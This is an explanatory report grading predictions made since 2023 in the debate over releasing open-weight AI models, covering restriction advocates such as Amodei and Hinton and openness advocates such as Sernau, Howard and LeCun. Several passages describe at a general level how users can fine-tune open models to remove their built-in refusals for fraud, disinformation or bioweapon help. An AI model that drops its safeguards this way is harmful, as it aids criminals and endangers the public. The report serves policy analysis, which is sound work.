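# Predictions in the debate over open-weight AI since 2023, and how they have turned out

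## What open weights are, and how the predictions are graded

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine what it produces from a given input. Anyone who has them can run the model and alter it. Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. People can use a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, only through its developer's app or programming interface (API), which lets other software send the model requests.

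Whether developers should release the weights of their strongest models became a political question in early 2023. Meta had offered the weights of its first LLaMA model to researchers who accepted a non-commercial licence. Someone leaked them, and two US senators, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg to raise concerns about the leak. Two loose camps have argued over the question since. Restriction advocates say developers should test, limit or withhold weights above some level of capability, though few want a ban on all open models. Openness advocates say release should stay lawful and common, with few or no special limits. People in both camps have made predictions about weapons, crime, competition, China, safety research and the effects of law, and enough time has passed to judge some of them.

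### What a downloader gets

Training is the expensive part of developing a model. The Llama 2 models took 3.3 million processor-hours to train, which *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) priced at around $6 million. Leading models now cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research written with guidance from over 100 experts. Someone who downloads the weights gets the trained model and pays only for the hardware to run it.

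A user of a closed model sends it a request and gets an answer. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a closed model, which means training it further on their own examples, within limits the developer sets. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it on any data, compress it to run on cheaper machines, remove parts of it, or record what happens inside it as it runs. This lets a hospital use the model without sending patient records to another company, but a fraudster can also use it without being monitored and try to train away the refusals its developer built in.

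Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that set open models apart: broader access, greater customisability, local use, the developer's inability to withdraw the model, and the developer's inability to monitor or moderate its use. However, many people run open models on rented servers, and the companies that host the models know which ones their customers use. These companies could do some of the monitoring that the developer cannot, though they could not monitor anyone who runs the model at home.

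### Why nobody can take a release back

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, an open-weight language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had missed a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it, and copies soon spread across the internet, as 404 Media reported in *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. Copies of LLaMA had spread in much the same way after it leaked a year before.

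Bengio and colleagues consider removing a model from hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub a significant barrier to casual misuse. But a motivated person can still find a copy or keep one. The developer of a closed model can fix a flaw for every user at once, while the developer of an open one can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, says that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Licence terms do little to make up for this, since they are hard to enforce when the developer cannot see who is using the model.

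Neither camp has much reason to dispute any of this, but they disagree about what follows from it. Advocates of restriction see the asymmetry as a reason to wait, because a developer who withholds weights can still release them later, but can't recall them after release. Permanence is also useful, though. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and scientists can then no longer repeat experiments that depended on them.

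### Open weights and open source

Most downloadable models are not open source, although many people use the term for all of them. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, requires a developer to publish the weights, the code used to prepare the data and train the model, and detailed information about the training data, all on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. When volunteers tested the definition on existing models, Pythia, OLMo and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed because of missing components, restrictive terms or both.

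The definition is disputed. It lets developers withhold training data that they cannot lawfully share, such as medical records, if they describe it in detail. Schneier objects in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"* that a neural network's training data is its source code, so a definition that doesn't require it makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative answers that a stricter rule would limit open-source AI to a tiny niche of models trained only on open data.

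People in this debate often say "open source" when they mean open weights, but some of the benefits they predict require more than the weights. For example, researchers need the training data to trace how a bias in it ended up in the model. A prediction that they will be able to do this could come true for OLMo, whose training data is public, and fail for Llama, whose training data is not.

### Marginal risk, step by step

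Marginal risk is the harm an open model adds beyond what closed models, the internet and other existing tools already allow. Kapoor and colleagues set out six steps for estimating it, adapted from threat analysis in computer security. Spear phishing, the use of personalised emails to trick people into giving up passwords or money, is a simple example. A criminal who uses an open model to write such an email might otherwise have written it himself or used a closed model, so the open model did not necessarily cause the fraud.

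1. Identify the threat, including who the attacker is and what resources he has. Take a fraudster with little skill who picks the targets and leaves the writing to a model. A state intelligence service would need a separate analysis.
2. Establish the existing risk without open models. Fraudsters were sending such emails long before language models existed, so the analyst needs to know how often the emails worked and how much they cost the victims.
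3. Establish the existing defences. Email services and operating systems filter out suspicious messages, whether a person or a machine wrote them.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The analyst has to find out whether the fraudster gets more emails past the filters, or deceives more people, than he would with a closed model or with none. A demonstration that the model writes good emails cheaply does not settle this, because writing may never have been the hard part.
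5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to whatever risk is new. Email providers can improve their filters, perhaps with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One assumption here would be that filters keep working as models improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to Julian Hazell's 2023 paper on spear phishing. They found that it specified the threat clearly and included some discussion of existing risk and possible new defences, but did not adequately analyse existing defences, give evidence that open models help attackers get round them, or state its assumptions explicitly. Six of the seven misuse studies they examined, on subjects from bioweapons to voice cloning, were incomplete in this sense. The group added that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. In their own analysis, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches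 for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images of real people.

The 25 authors included staff of Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which release or host open models. The paper dates from February 2024, when models were far weaker than they are now. The steps are still useful, but they do not weigh risks against benefits, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge, and they leave out dangers that nobody has thought of yet. They also put the burden of proof on whoever claims a harm. Missing evidence at step 4 can mean that the risk is small, or that nobody has done the experiment.

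Estimates of marginal risk also depend heavily on the baseline. Bengio and colleagues point out that if each new open model is compared only with the one before, every release can look harmless while the total risk climbs. In a hypothetical case where each release raises some risk by 5 percent over the last, the risk is 63 percent higher after ten releases, though no single release added much. A claim that marginal risk is "low" therefore means little unless the reader knows the baseline.

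### The four grades

A prediction can be graded if it has a speaker, a date, an outcome that outsiders could observe, and either a deadline or a trigger. For example, "By the end of 2025 an open-weight model will match GPT-4 on these tests" has an observable outcome and a deadline, but "Open models will be dangerous" has no observable outcome.

The examples of each grade come from *AI predictions for 2027*, the public scorecard of the State of AI Report, an annual review that has made forecasts since 2018.

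| Grade | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Borne out | The outcome happened as worded, within the deadline | A 2024 forecast that an open-source alternative would beat OpenAI's o1 on a range of reasoning tests; DeepSeek-R1 did so on three |
| Partly borne out | The direction was right, but a stated condition failed, such as the size, the actor or the cause | A 2025 forecast that an AI-driven attack would trigger an emergency NATO or UN debate; AI risks reached the UN Security Council in September 2026, but no such attack had prompted the debate |
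| Not borne out | The deadline passed, or the trigger occurred, and the outcome did not follow | A 2023 forecast that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year |
| Untested | The deadline lies after December 2026, or the trigger has not occurred | A 2026 forecast, due in 2027, that an AI-led attack will steal a leading closed model's complete weights |

The billion-dollar forecast was wrong only about the date, because what it predicted happened later. This report still grades such a prediction as not borne out, but notes when it came true. A prediction with no date can succeed but cannot fairly fail, so it gets less credit for succeeding. Conditional predictions, of the form "if A happens, B will follow", are untested until A happens.

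Graders have the most room for leniency in how they count partial successes. By the State of AI Report team's own count, 69 forecasts had been graded once the 2026 edition was out: 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. (In July 2026, before that edition, the count was 59, with 31 hits, 8 partials and 20 misses.) Counting only full hits gives a success rate of 48 percent. The team also publishes a figure that gives partials half credit, which is 57 percent. Counting every partial as a success would give 67 percent. The choice matters even more for the ten forecasts made in 2025, where two hits and five partials give 20 percent on the strict count and 45 percent with half credit.

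The team grades its own forecasts and invites readers to be suspicious of the predictions it grades as partly right. Some of the hits deserve suspicion too. In 2021 the team predicted that small image-recognition models would match the best existing score with a tenth of the parameters. It later graded this a hit, citing a model that scored 89.53 percent against 90.88 and had about a fifth of the parameters, so it met neither condition. Readers can catch this only because the team publishes the original wording and a reason beside every grade, which is a good reason to do the same with anybody's predictions.

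### Where a scorecard can mislead

The State of AI team writes its list of predictions in advance and grades all of them. The debate over open weights has no such list, so its predictions are scattered across papers, testimony, blog posts and interviews, and anyone collecting them in 2026 already knows which ones turned out to be embarrassing. A percentage score for each camp would mostly reflect who picked the quotations. It makes more sense to grade predictions one at a time, choosing those that were important to the debate when people made them.

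People on the same side of the debate also differ in what they predict. Someone can want safety tests before release without predicting a pandemic, or defend open weights without promising that they will never help a criminal. Each grade therefore applies only to the person or people who made the claim.

Vague wording makes some predictions hard to grade. "Soon" might mean six months or ten years, and "could" is compatible with every outcome unless the claim is about something an experiment can measure. Predictions about rare events are even harder to grade. The State of AI team points out that a forecaster who always predicted that nothing unusual would happen would score well and tell us nothing. Similarly, "there will be no catastrophe this year" is an easy forecast to get right. A person who put the chance of a disaster at 5 percent was not wrong just because it didn't happen.

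Some harms also go undetected. Bengio and colleagues report that misuse of AI for fraud, blackmail and sexual imagery is well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe it is remain limited. The gap is probably worse for open models, because their developers usually have no logs to search for abuse, whereas the developer of a closed model can search its logs and publish what it finds. A tally of reported incidents will therefore tend to undercount harms from open models, so a low number is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, though it isn't evidence of hidden harm either.

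Finally, a warning can prevent the harm it predicts. In February 2019 OpenAI, worried about mass-produced disinformation among other things, held back the largest versions of its language model GPT-2 and released them in stages until November. It found no evidence of misuse during that time. The fear may have been exaggerated, or the delay may have given others time to prepare, and we can't tell which from the outcome alone. A grader can check whether anyone acted on the warning, and whether the harm appeared where nobody did.

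## What advocates of restriction predicted, and why

OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023 and disclosed almost nothing about how it had built the model. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said that competition was a bigger reason for this than safety at the time, but that safety would become more important as models improved. He called OpenAI's earlier openness a mistake and predicted that "in a few years" it would be "completely obvious to everyone that open-sourcing AI is just not wise" (James Vincent, The Verge, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*).

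Other people soon made more specific predictions about crime, elections and weapons. Most of them relied on the same few premises.

### The argument

The argument for restriction starts with the growing capability of AI models. Sutskever expected that at some point it would be "quite easy, if one wanted, to cause a great deal of harm" with them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, estimated the rate of growth in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), which he gave to a US Senate subcommittee that July. He said that developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became about twice as efficient every year. He multiplied the three together as a rough measure of an AI system's power. On his figures, that measure grows by a factor of about 6 to 20 each year, or 32 to 400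 over two years.

The second premise is that a developer can't recall a model or police its use once the weights are public. Amodei told the senators at the hearing that after an uncontrolled release the matter is "entirely out of your hands" (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2023).

Advocates of restriction also worried about how many people would have access to open models. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, told Tech Monitor after a lecture in Cambridge in 2023 that open source "enables more crazies to do crazy things". Even if almost everyone who downloaded a model used it well, one person in a million could do enormous harm if the model enabled them to start a pandemic.

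Predictions of ordinary crime need only the first two premises. If models can write convincing lies, and nobody can stop a criminal from using an open one, some criminals will use them. Predictions of catastrophe also need the third premise and two assumptions that speakers often left unsaid. The first is that a lack of knowledge, rather than a lack of materials, laboratory skill or desire, stops most would-be mass killers. The second is that defenders with the same models can't keep up. Amodei argued for the first assumption in 2023 and for the second in 2026.

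### Crime and elections

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg on 6 June 2023, about three months after LLaMA leaked, and listed spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment as possible misuses (US Senate letter, 2023). They wrote that it was "easy to imagine LLaMA being adopted by spammers and those engaged in cybercrime", and that a model like it, once public, "will always be available to bad actors".

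The senators supported their prediction by pointing out that LLaMA wrote a note from someone pretending to be a person's son and asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. The difference is real, but it is weak evidence that LLaMA adds risk, because a fraudster can write such a note himself. The senators also acknowledged that people had already misused ChatGPT for malware, phishing and financial fraud despite its safeguards. They claimed only that closed models were easier to update and control "at least at this stage." Because they didn't say how much crime they expected or by when, their prediction could not be proved wrong, though a few cases would be enough to confirm it.

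When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Sutskever why more foreign governments weren't using GPT for propaganda or scams, Sutskever said that some of this might already be happening, and that he could imagine them trying open-source models for it.

David Evan Harris, who had worked on Meta's civic integrity and responsible AI teams, focused on democracy. He wrote in *What happens when open source AI falls into the wrong hands?* (2023) that the LLaMA leak left him terrified of what could happen next. The following January, at the start of a US election year, he argued in *IEEE Spectrum* (2024) that "unsecured" AI, his term for models with open weights, posed "an enormous risk that we are not yet able to contain". He suggested readers ask ChatGPT, Bard or Claude to misbehave, for instance by writing inflammatory text messages to make swing-state voters angrier about immigration. Their developers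 had trained these chatbots to refuse, but someone with an open model could remove its refusals.

Harris's example is about what a model will write. He did not say how many such messages voters would receive in 2024 or whether they would change anyone's vote, and others who warned about election interference rarely said either. Anyone grading his prediction therefore has to decide how much disinformation would have counted as the harm he had in mind.

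### Biological weapons and other catastrophes

Amodei made the most precise of the early forecasts. He told the Senate that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks, and that the AI systems of 2023 could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating to the systems he expected in two to three years, he saw a "substantial risk" that AI would "be able to fill in all the missing pieces", but he did not predict a biological attack. In his written testimony he attached a condition: "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place".

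His prediction therefore covered July 2025 to July 2026. He omitted the condition about guardrails from the shorter version he read out at the hearing, but returned to it at the end. When asked what Congress should do, he said he would target 2025 and 2026, with "maybe even some chance of 2024", and warned of "a really bad time" if nothing restrained what people could do with AI by then.

The forecast came from a six-month study Anthropic had done with biosecurity experts. Amodei described the results only in outline and offered senators a private briefing. He said officials whom Anthropic had already briefed found the results disquieting. Outsiders could not check how many steps the models had filled in, or how well. The extrapolation was also weaker than it sounded, because fast growth in computing power is a good reason to expect better models but not a basis for predicting the year in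 which one will master the last few steps of a laboratory procedure.

Amodei said little about open models in his written testimony. He listed three ways bad actors could get around the precautions of responsible companies: they could build their own AI, steal a company's model, or repurpose open-source models "if powerful enough open-source models become available". When Blumenthal raised the subject near the end of the hearing, Amodei said he thought the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited", and that for small and medium models the benefits might outweigh the harms. But he believed that continuing to scale up open models was "going down a very dangerous path".

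Amodei's estimate of two to three years applied to frontier models, the most capable ones at any given time, which were closed. Open models would reach the same point later, after whatever lag separated them from closed models, so he did not set July 2026 as a deadline for a dangerous open model.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, testified beside him. Bengio had supported open source for his whole career, and said only a tiny minority of open-source code could be dangerous. But he expected that as AI systems improved, bad actors would need little expertise or computing power to misuse them. He repeated Hinton's question of whether you would allow people to open-source nuclear bombs if they were software.

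Hinton used the comparison himself at a conference in Toronto in February 2024, according to *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says* (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024). Releasing big models, he said, "is like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", the American chain of electronics shops, because bad actors can fine-tune them "for all sorts of bad things". The comparison shows why permanence matters, since nobody can take a bomb back from a buyer who has hidden it. But it is misleading about how the harm would happen, because a nuclear weapon is destructive as sold, while a terrorist with advice from a language model still has to obtain a pathogen, grow it and spread it. People disagree about how much easier the advice makes those steps, and anyone who uses the comparison takes the answer for granted.

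In December 2024 Hinton explained his reasoning more fully in the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). He said AI made it much more efficient to design viruses like the one that causes Covid, and that this would "soon" be relatively easy, so "one crazy person can cause endless chaos". He argued that releasing the weights of a large model would make this much easier. He also said that phishing attacks had risen by 1,200 percent the year before, probably in large part because of language models. He didn't separate open models from closed ones in that figure, so it is little evidence of what open release added. He gave no date for his forecast about viruses beyond "soon".

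Seger, Dreksler and colleagues made the most cautious version of the case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). Many of them worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. They accepted that open source had done a great deal of good for software, but argued that the risks of releasing some highly capable models in the near future might outweigh the benefits. In that case, they argued, developers should not open-source those models, at least at first, and should look for other ways to get the same benefits. Their prediction is about models above a certain level of capability, not about a date, so the absence of a catastrophe by 2026 counts against it only if someone has released a model above that level.

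### A forecast that points the other way

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought the open models of the time were "pretty good", but that this would "likely change fairly dramatically in the next couple years". The leading companies had stopped publishing their best ideas about algorithms, so he expected developers of open models to fall behind. He worried mainly that China would steal those ideas and the weights of closed models, and he wanted American companies to guard them much more closely.

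His forecast is in tension with the others. If open models fell far behind, they would gain dangerous capabilities late, and governments would have years to prepare after seeing the same capabilities in closed models. Restricting open release would then be less urgent, and Amodei's worry about open models would be much less pressing than if they stayed close behind. The forecast's window ended around June 2026, and its accuracy is assessed in the section on whether open models would keep up.

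### How much they wanted to restrict

Harris and Hinton wanted immediate limits on open models. In *How to Regulate Unsecured "Open-Source" AI*, Harris (2023) argued that open systems "deserve no exemptions" from rules for high-risk AI, and that developers and deployers should be liable for the harm they cause, including through foreseeable misuse. According to Sumability's summary of his *IEEE Spectrum* article, he also recommended a pause on new releases, and licences and audits for powerful models. Hinton urged regulators to close off large language models, and in the Nobel interview he called it "crazy" that people were releasing their weights. Harris still thought the open-source movement had an important role, because no single company should control access to AI.

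A second group, which included Seger and colleagues and, in 2023, Sutskever, wanted limits only above some level of capability. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), published a month after his interview in The Verge, Sutskever said that openness keeps AI's builders from concentrating power and that AI was not yet very capable, but that open-sourcing the powerful models of the future would be irresponsible. Bengio wanted the government to define which systems were dangerous, keep revising the definition, and make sure that developers evaluated new models carefully before releasing them. The weakness of this position is that somebody has to set the threshold. Blumenthal and Hawley asked Meta whether it had one, based on a model's capabilities or number of parameters, but they didn't propose one.

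Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and the third witness at the hearing, suggested that holding developers liable for harm could be part of the solution. If a company sold enriched uranium in supermarkets with a label telling customers not to use too much in one place, he said, nobody would excuse the company when a customer built a bomb. Liability doesn't require a threshold set in advance, but it works by making developers pay for the damage, and no developer could afford the damage from a pandemic.

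The third position, which Amodei holds, is that governments should require tests and otherwise leave release alone. This is closer to a threshold than it looks. In 2023 he wanted new models to pass "a rigorous battery of safety tests" before release, which would restrict any model that failed. But supporters of a threshold are prepared to say in advance that sufficiently capable models should stay closed, while Amodei would wait for the test results before deciding.

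Some people expect serious harm from open models but don't yet support any of these measures. The 2026 post *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, for example, calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and does not support regulating open AI today. It says people should use the remaining time to look for alternatives, if any exist.

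### Amodei's post of July 2026

In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. Some US officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. Many technology companies signed a letter defending open weights, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that critics, including the White House adviser David Sacks, accused the company of using safety to protect its business. Amodei replied in a post on Anthropic's website, about three years after his Senate testimony.

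He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His testimony is consistent with this, but his emphasis has changed. In 2023 he asked the senators to concentrate on misuse, above all in biology. In 2026 he called misuse his secondary concern, after the risk that an authoritarian government builds more powerful AI than the United States and uses it for military superiority or repression. He argued that this danger doesn't depend on whether such a government publishes the weights, since the most dangerous model might be one trained in secret for an army.

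Amodei still thinks that open models may carry more risk of misuse than closed ones, for the same reasons he gave in 2023. But he sees no point in banning American businesses from using them, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the ones who misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological attack. He instead supports stricter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China and a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, both meant mainly to slow Chinese developers. He also supports mandatory safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He admits that the testing would have to be global and would need the Chinese Communist Party's agreement, but thinks this may be possible because China doesn't want AI-made biological weapons either.

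He agrees with the letter that open weights widen access to AI, give customers more control, and strengthen competition in at least some uses. He rejects its claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and considers the opposite at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even when everything goes well.

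This assumption about defence was mostly missing from the case in 2023. It is plausible for biology but less obviously true of software, where a defender can sometimes fix a flaw in hours. Amodei himself, writing at the end of the window he gave the Senate, describes what he worries "may" happen and wants tests to settle the question.

If users can remove an open model's safeguards, a tester has to judge what the model can do without them, so one with dangerous knowledge will fail those tests even if it refuses harmful requests. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that might make open models safer. Unless such methods work, mandatory tests would keep the most capable models closed, which is what supporters of a threshold want.

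On the accusation of self-interest, Amodei acknowledges that a ban would shield American AI companies from competition but says this was never his goal. A crackdown on distillation would also help Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. But many of the letter's signatories also have a commercial interest. Nvidia, for example, sells the chips that people use to run open models. These motives are a reason to check each side's claims against evidence, but they don't show which side is right.

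### Did it become obvious to everyone?

Sutskever's prediction was about opinion, so whether it came true doesn't depend on how much harm open models have done. Two days after the interview appeared, Mollman (2023) wrote in *OpenAI is getting trolled for its name after refusing to be open* that Sutskever's view "may well gain more adherents" as people misused AI more often.

OpenAI itself moved towards openness. In a Reddit question-and-answer session on 31 January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he personally thought "we have been on the wrong side of history here" (quoted in Neuron Makers' *Open Versus Closed*) and that the company needed a different open-source strategy. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July 2026, after first abstaining, OpenAI signed the letter in defence of open weights, as did Google, Microsoft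 and Meta.

Sutskever's prediction is **not borne out**. More than three years have passed, which is a fair reading of "a few years", and open-sourcing AI has not become obviously unwise even to the company he was speaking for. "Everyone" is an impossible standard, but the prediction also fails if the word means most of the industry. Even the chief executive of Anthropic, the most prominent company that refused to sign the letter, calls harmless open models a public good. Signatures are imperfect evidence of what people believe, especially when the signers have products to sell, but these are hard to reconcile with a consensus that release is a bad idea.

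In the same interview, Sutskever said that if AI becomes "extremely, unbelievably potent", it makes no sense to open-source it. OpenAI's change of course doesn't refute this, because the company still keeps its strongest models closed. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024, so the company's later decisions don't show whether he changed his mind. His claim will remain untested until someone builds a system as powerful as the one he described.

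## What advocates of openness predicted, and why

In early April 2023, a few weeks after Sutskever said that open-sourcing AI would come to look unwise, a senior engineer at Google told colleagues in a memo that open source was about to beat both Google and OpenAI. The memo leaked a month later, and Fortune (2023) identified its author as Luke Sernau.

People who opposed restrictions on releasing model weights made four main arguments: that models and the knowledge of how to build them would spread regardless, that broad access helps defenders and researchers, that closed control would concentrate power in a few companies, and that warnings about new technology tend to go beyond the evidence. Few people relied on all four. It is hard to believe both that models will spread anyway and that a few companies could monopolise them, though Jeremy Howard argued for both.

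### The Google memo

Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the full text on 4 May at SemiAnalysis, a research firm, under the title *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They said it was one employee's opinion and that they disagreed with it.

Sernau's case depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique that makes fine-tuning cheap. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers called matrices, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in a matrix W. LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns a correction, BA, to add to it, where B and A are two thin matrices multiplied together. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, they hold 65,536 in total, 256 times fewer. Sernau wrote that the reduction could be as much as several thousandfold. Corrections can also be added together, so one person can train a model to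 follow instructions and another can then improve its dialogue.

He therefore expected thousands of people making $100 improvements to outpace a company that kept retraining a giant model from scratch. As evidence, he listed what volunteers and universities had done in the six weeks after LLaMA leaked. Berkeley's Koala cost $100 to train, and more than half the time users either preferred it to ChatGPT or had no preference. A model from the Open Assistant project won 48.3 percent of comparisons with ChatGPT.

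Sernau predicted that open-source alternatives to OpenAI "can and will eventually eclipse them unless they change their stance". He told Google not to expect to catch up, and predicted that people "will not pay for a restricted model" when free, unrestricted ones are "comparable in quality". He called control over how people use models "a fiction", because anyone who wanted to use a model for a forbidden purpose could pick a free one instead.

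The prediction about OpenAI has no deadline, and Sernau could cite its condition if it fails, since OpenAI released open-weight models in 2025. The prediction about payment is easier to grade, but only for periods when free models were comparable to paid ones.

Sernau's evidence did not fully support his conclusion. Most of the cheap models on his list started from LLaMA, which Meta had paid to train, and one of the best, Vicuna, was trained on ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online. These models showed that adapting a strong model had become cheap, but someone still had to build that model first. He did mention that the chip company Cerebras had trained models from scratch, but they used the design of GPT-3, which was almost three years old. Users' preferences in short chats are also a poor test of whether a model can solve hard problems.

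### Howard on power

Howard (2023), *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, was published on 10 July in response to a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models, and possibly licences to develop them. Many of the white paper's writers had connections to OpenAI or Google. Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI models.

He thought that if AI stopped improving, licensing would be unnecessary and might help incumbents, but "we can live with it". He thought licensing would be much more dangerous if AI became the most powerful technology in history, which is the case it is meant for.

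He reasons that a general-purpose model is like a computer or a pen, in that nobody can guarantee people won't use it for harm. A regulator who insists on a guarantee therefore has to keep the weights from the public and let them use only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. The developer's employees still have the full model. They can fine-tune it, study how it works and use it to build the next one, so their advantage grows.

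Howard argued that everyone else who wants power then has a reason to get the weights. Some will steal them or bribe an employee, and others will spend the $100 million or so that he thought it had cost to train GPT-4. He therefore expected models to spread but power to remain concentrated, because the rich and the ruthless would get the models first. He predicted that the gap between these groups and everyone else would be unstable, and wrote that history shows violence is the only way to undo such differences.

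Howard called the attempt to control AI "pointless and ineffective". He said limits on computing power were "impossible to enforce", because people could train a model together on their home computers, as volunteers had pooled theirs for scientific projects such as Folding@home. He wrote that gamers then owned more computing capacity than AI developers. But Folding@home gives each computer a piece of work it can do alone, while machines training a single model have to keep exchanging results, which is slow over home internet connections.

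Howard also wrote "We have time", and cited a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 percent. That forecast is **untested** until 2043, but his advice to governments depended on it. He wanted them to wait and learn, because the effects of bad regulation might be impossible to undo. Advocates of restriction say the same about the effects of releasing weights, so the two sides disagree about which mistake would be harder to reverse. A law can be very hard to repeal once companies profit from it, as Howard pointed out, but repeal is still possible.

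In the meantime he wanted governments to regulate risky uses of AI, require disclosure, and protect sensitive equipment such as machines that print DNA. He argued that any AI able to exploit such equipment could also help defenders identify it. He admitted that securing every machine would be "a big job", though smaller than policing every computer.

### Safety through scrutiny

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared at the end of October 2023, just before governments met at Bletchley Park for the first AI safety summit. It said that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous", and called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". It also warned that rushing into the wrong kind of regulation could concentrate power and hurt competition. Its 1,821 signatories included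 the security expert Bruce Schneier, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral.

The prediction comes from computer security, where people generally regard secrecy as a poor defence. If anyone can inspect a system, more people will look for its flaws, and somebody will find and fix them before they do much damage. The signatories didn't say how much safer AI would become, or by when. They acknowledged that people can abuse open models and that they disagreed among themselves about how developers should release them.

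The analogy works well for some kinds of safety but is doubtful for others. Outside researchers can discover that a medical model gives bad advice about a drug, and hospitals can then stop relying on it. Scrutiny may also reveal that a model helps people make weapons, but an attacker using it won't switch to a corrected version.

In Mozilla's *Statement from Economists on the Importance of Open Source AI*, thirty economists, including Claudia Goldin and David Autor, called open source "generally a boon" for making products safe, but said there was "vigorous debate" about whether wider access creates new risks of misuse. They were more confident about the economy, predicting that open-source AI "will lower the barrier to entry" for new companies, which may then challenge the dominant ones, and that it would greatly benefit the world economy at very low cost.

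Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, repeated the argument about scrutiny in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026), writing that "Safety is not secrecy. Safety is error correction." He gave medicine and aviation as examples of fields that improved because people could openly challenge assumptions and discover mistakes. Both fields did improve this way, but their regulators also require tests before a new drug or aircraft reaches the public, and Amodei wants something similar for AI.

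### Earlier false alarms

Howard had written about OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 in 2019, and by 2023 he saw a familiar pattern. He quoted two policy analysts, Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro, who describe a "Tech Panic Cycle" in which fear of a new technology rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it. Their examples include the printing press and the phonograph. The economists used the example of encryption. Politicians once feared it would help criminals communicate, but the economists say most observers now agree that the harm has not been comparable to the economic benefits.

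These examples are a reason to ask for evidence, but they are poor evidence about AI, because whoever makes such a list can choose fears that faded. Howard's essay also mentions leaded petrol, a technology about which the early warnings were right. He uses it to show how long a bad but profitable solution can last, and says its inventor knew about lead poisoning because he had suffered from it.

Other advocates made a narrower request. In March 2024 Mozilla (2024) and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, organised a letter urging the White House and Congress to "exercise great caution" before regulating the publication of open models. The signatories wanted policymakers to consider marginal risk. This is a standard of proof rather than a forecast, so it would still apply even if some of the warnings came true.

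### LeCun and Zuckerberg

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, worried mainly about culture and democracy. He expected people to get most of their information through AI assistants, which would become "a repository of all human knowledge and culture" and a shared infrastructure like the internet. If a few assistants controlled what every citizen saw, he said, it would be "extremely dangerous for diversity of thought, for democracy, for just about everything" (Analytics India Magazine's *‘AI Platforms will Control What Everybody Sees,’ Says Meta’s AI Chief*). He concluded that the platforms had to be open source so that people from many cultures could adapt them.

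That autumn LeCun accused Hinton, Bengio and Russell of "fear-mongering" that gave corporate lobbyists ammunition, The Decoder reported. He thought the real disaster would be a few corporations taking control of AI. He called the idea that the AI of the time could wipe out humanity "preposterous". *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) reports that LeCun still thought fears about AI were overblown when he spoke at the UN's Open Source Week in 2026.

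At a Meta event on 30 November 2023, LeCun also made a prediction about research, which Verdict quoted: "If you do [AI research] in secret, you fall behind." Six months later, Aschenbrenner predicted almost the reverse, that open developers would fall behind.

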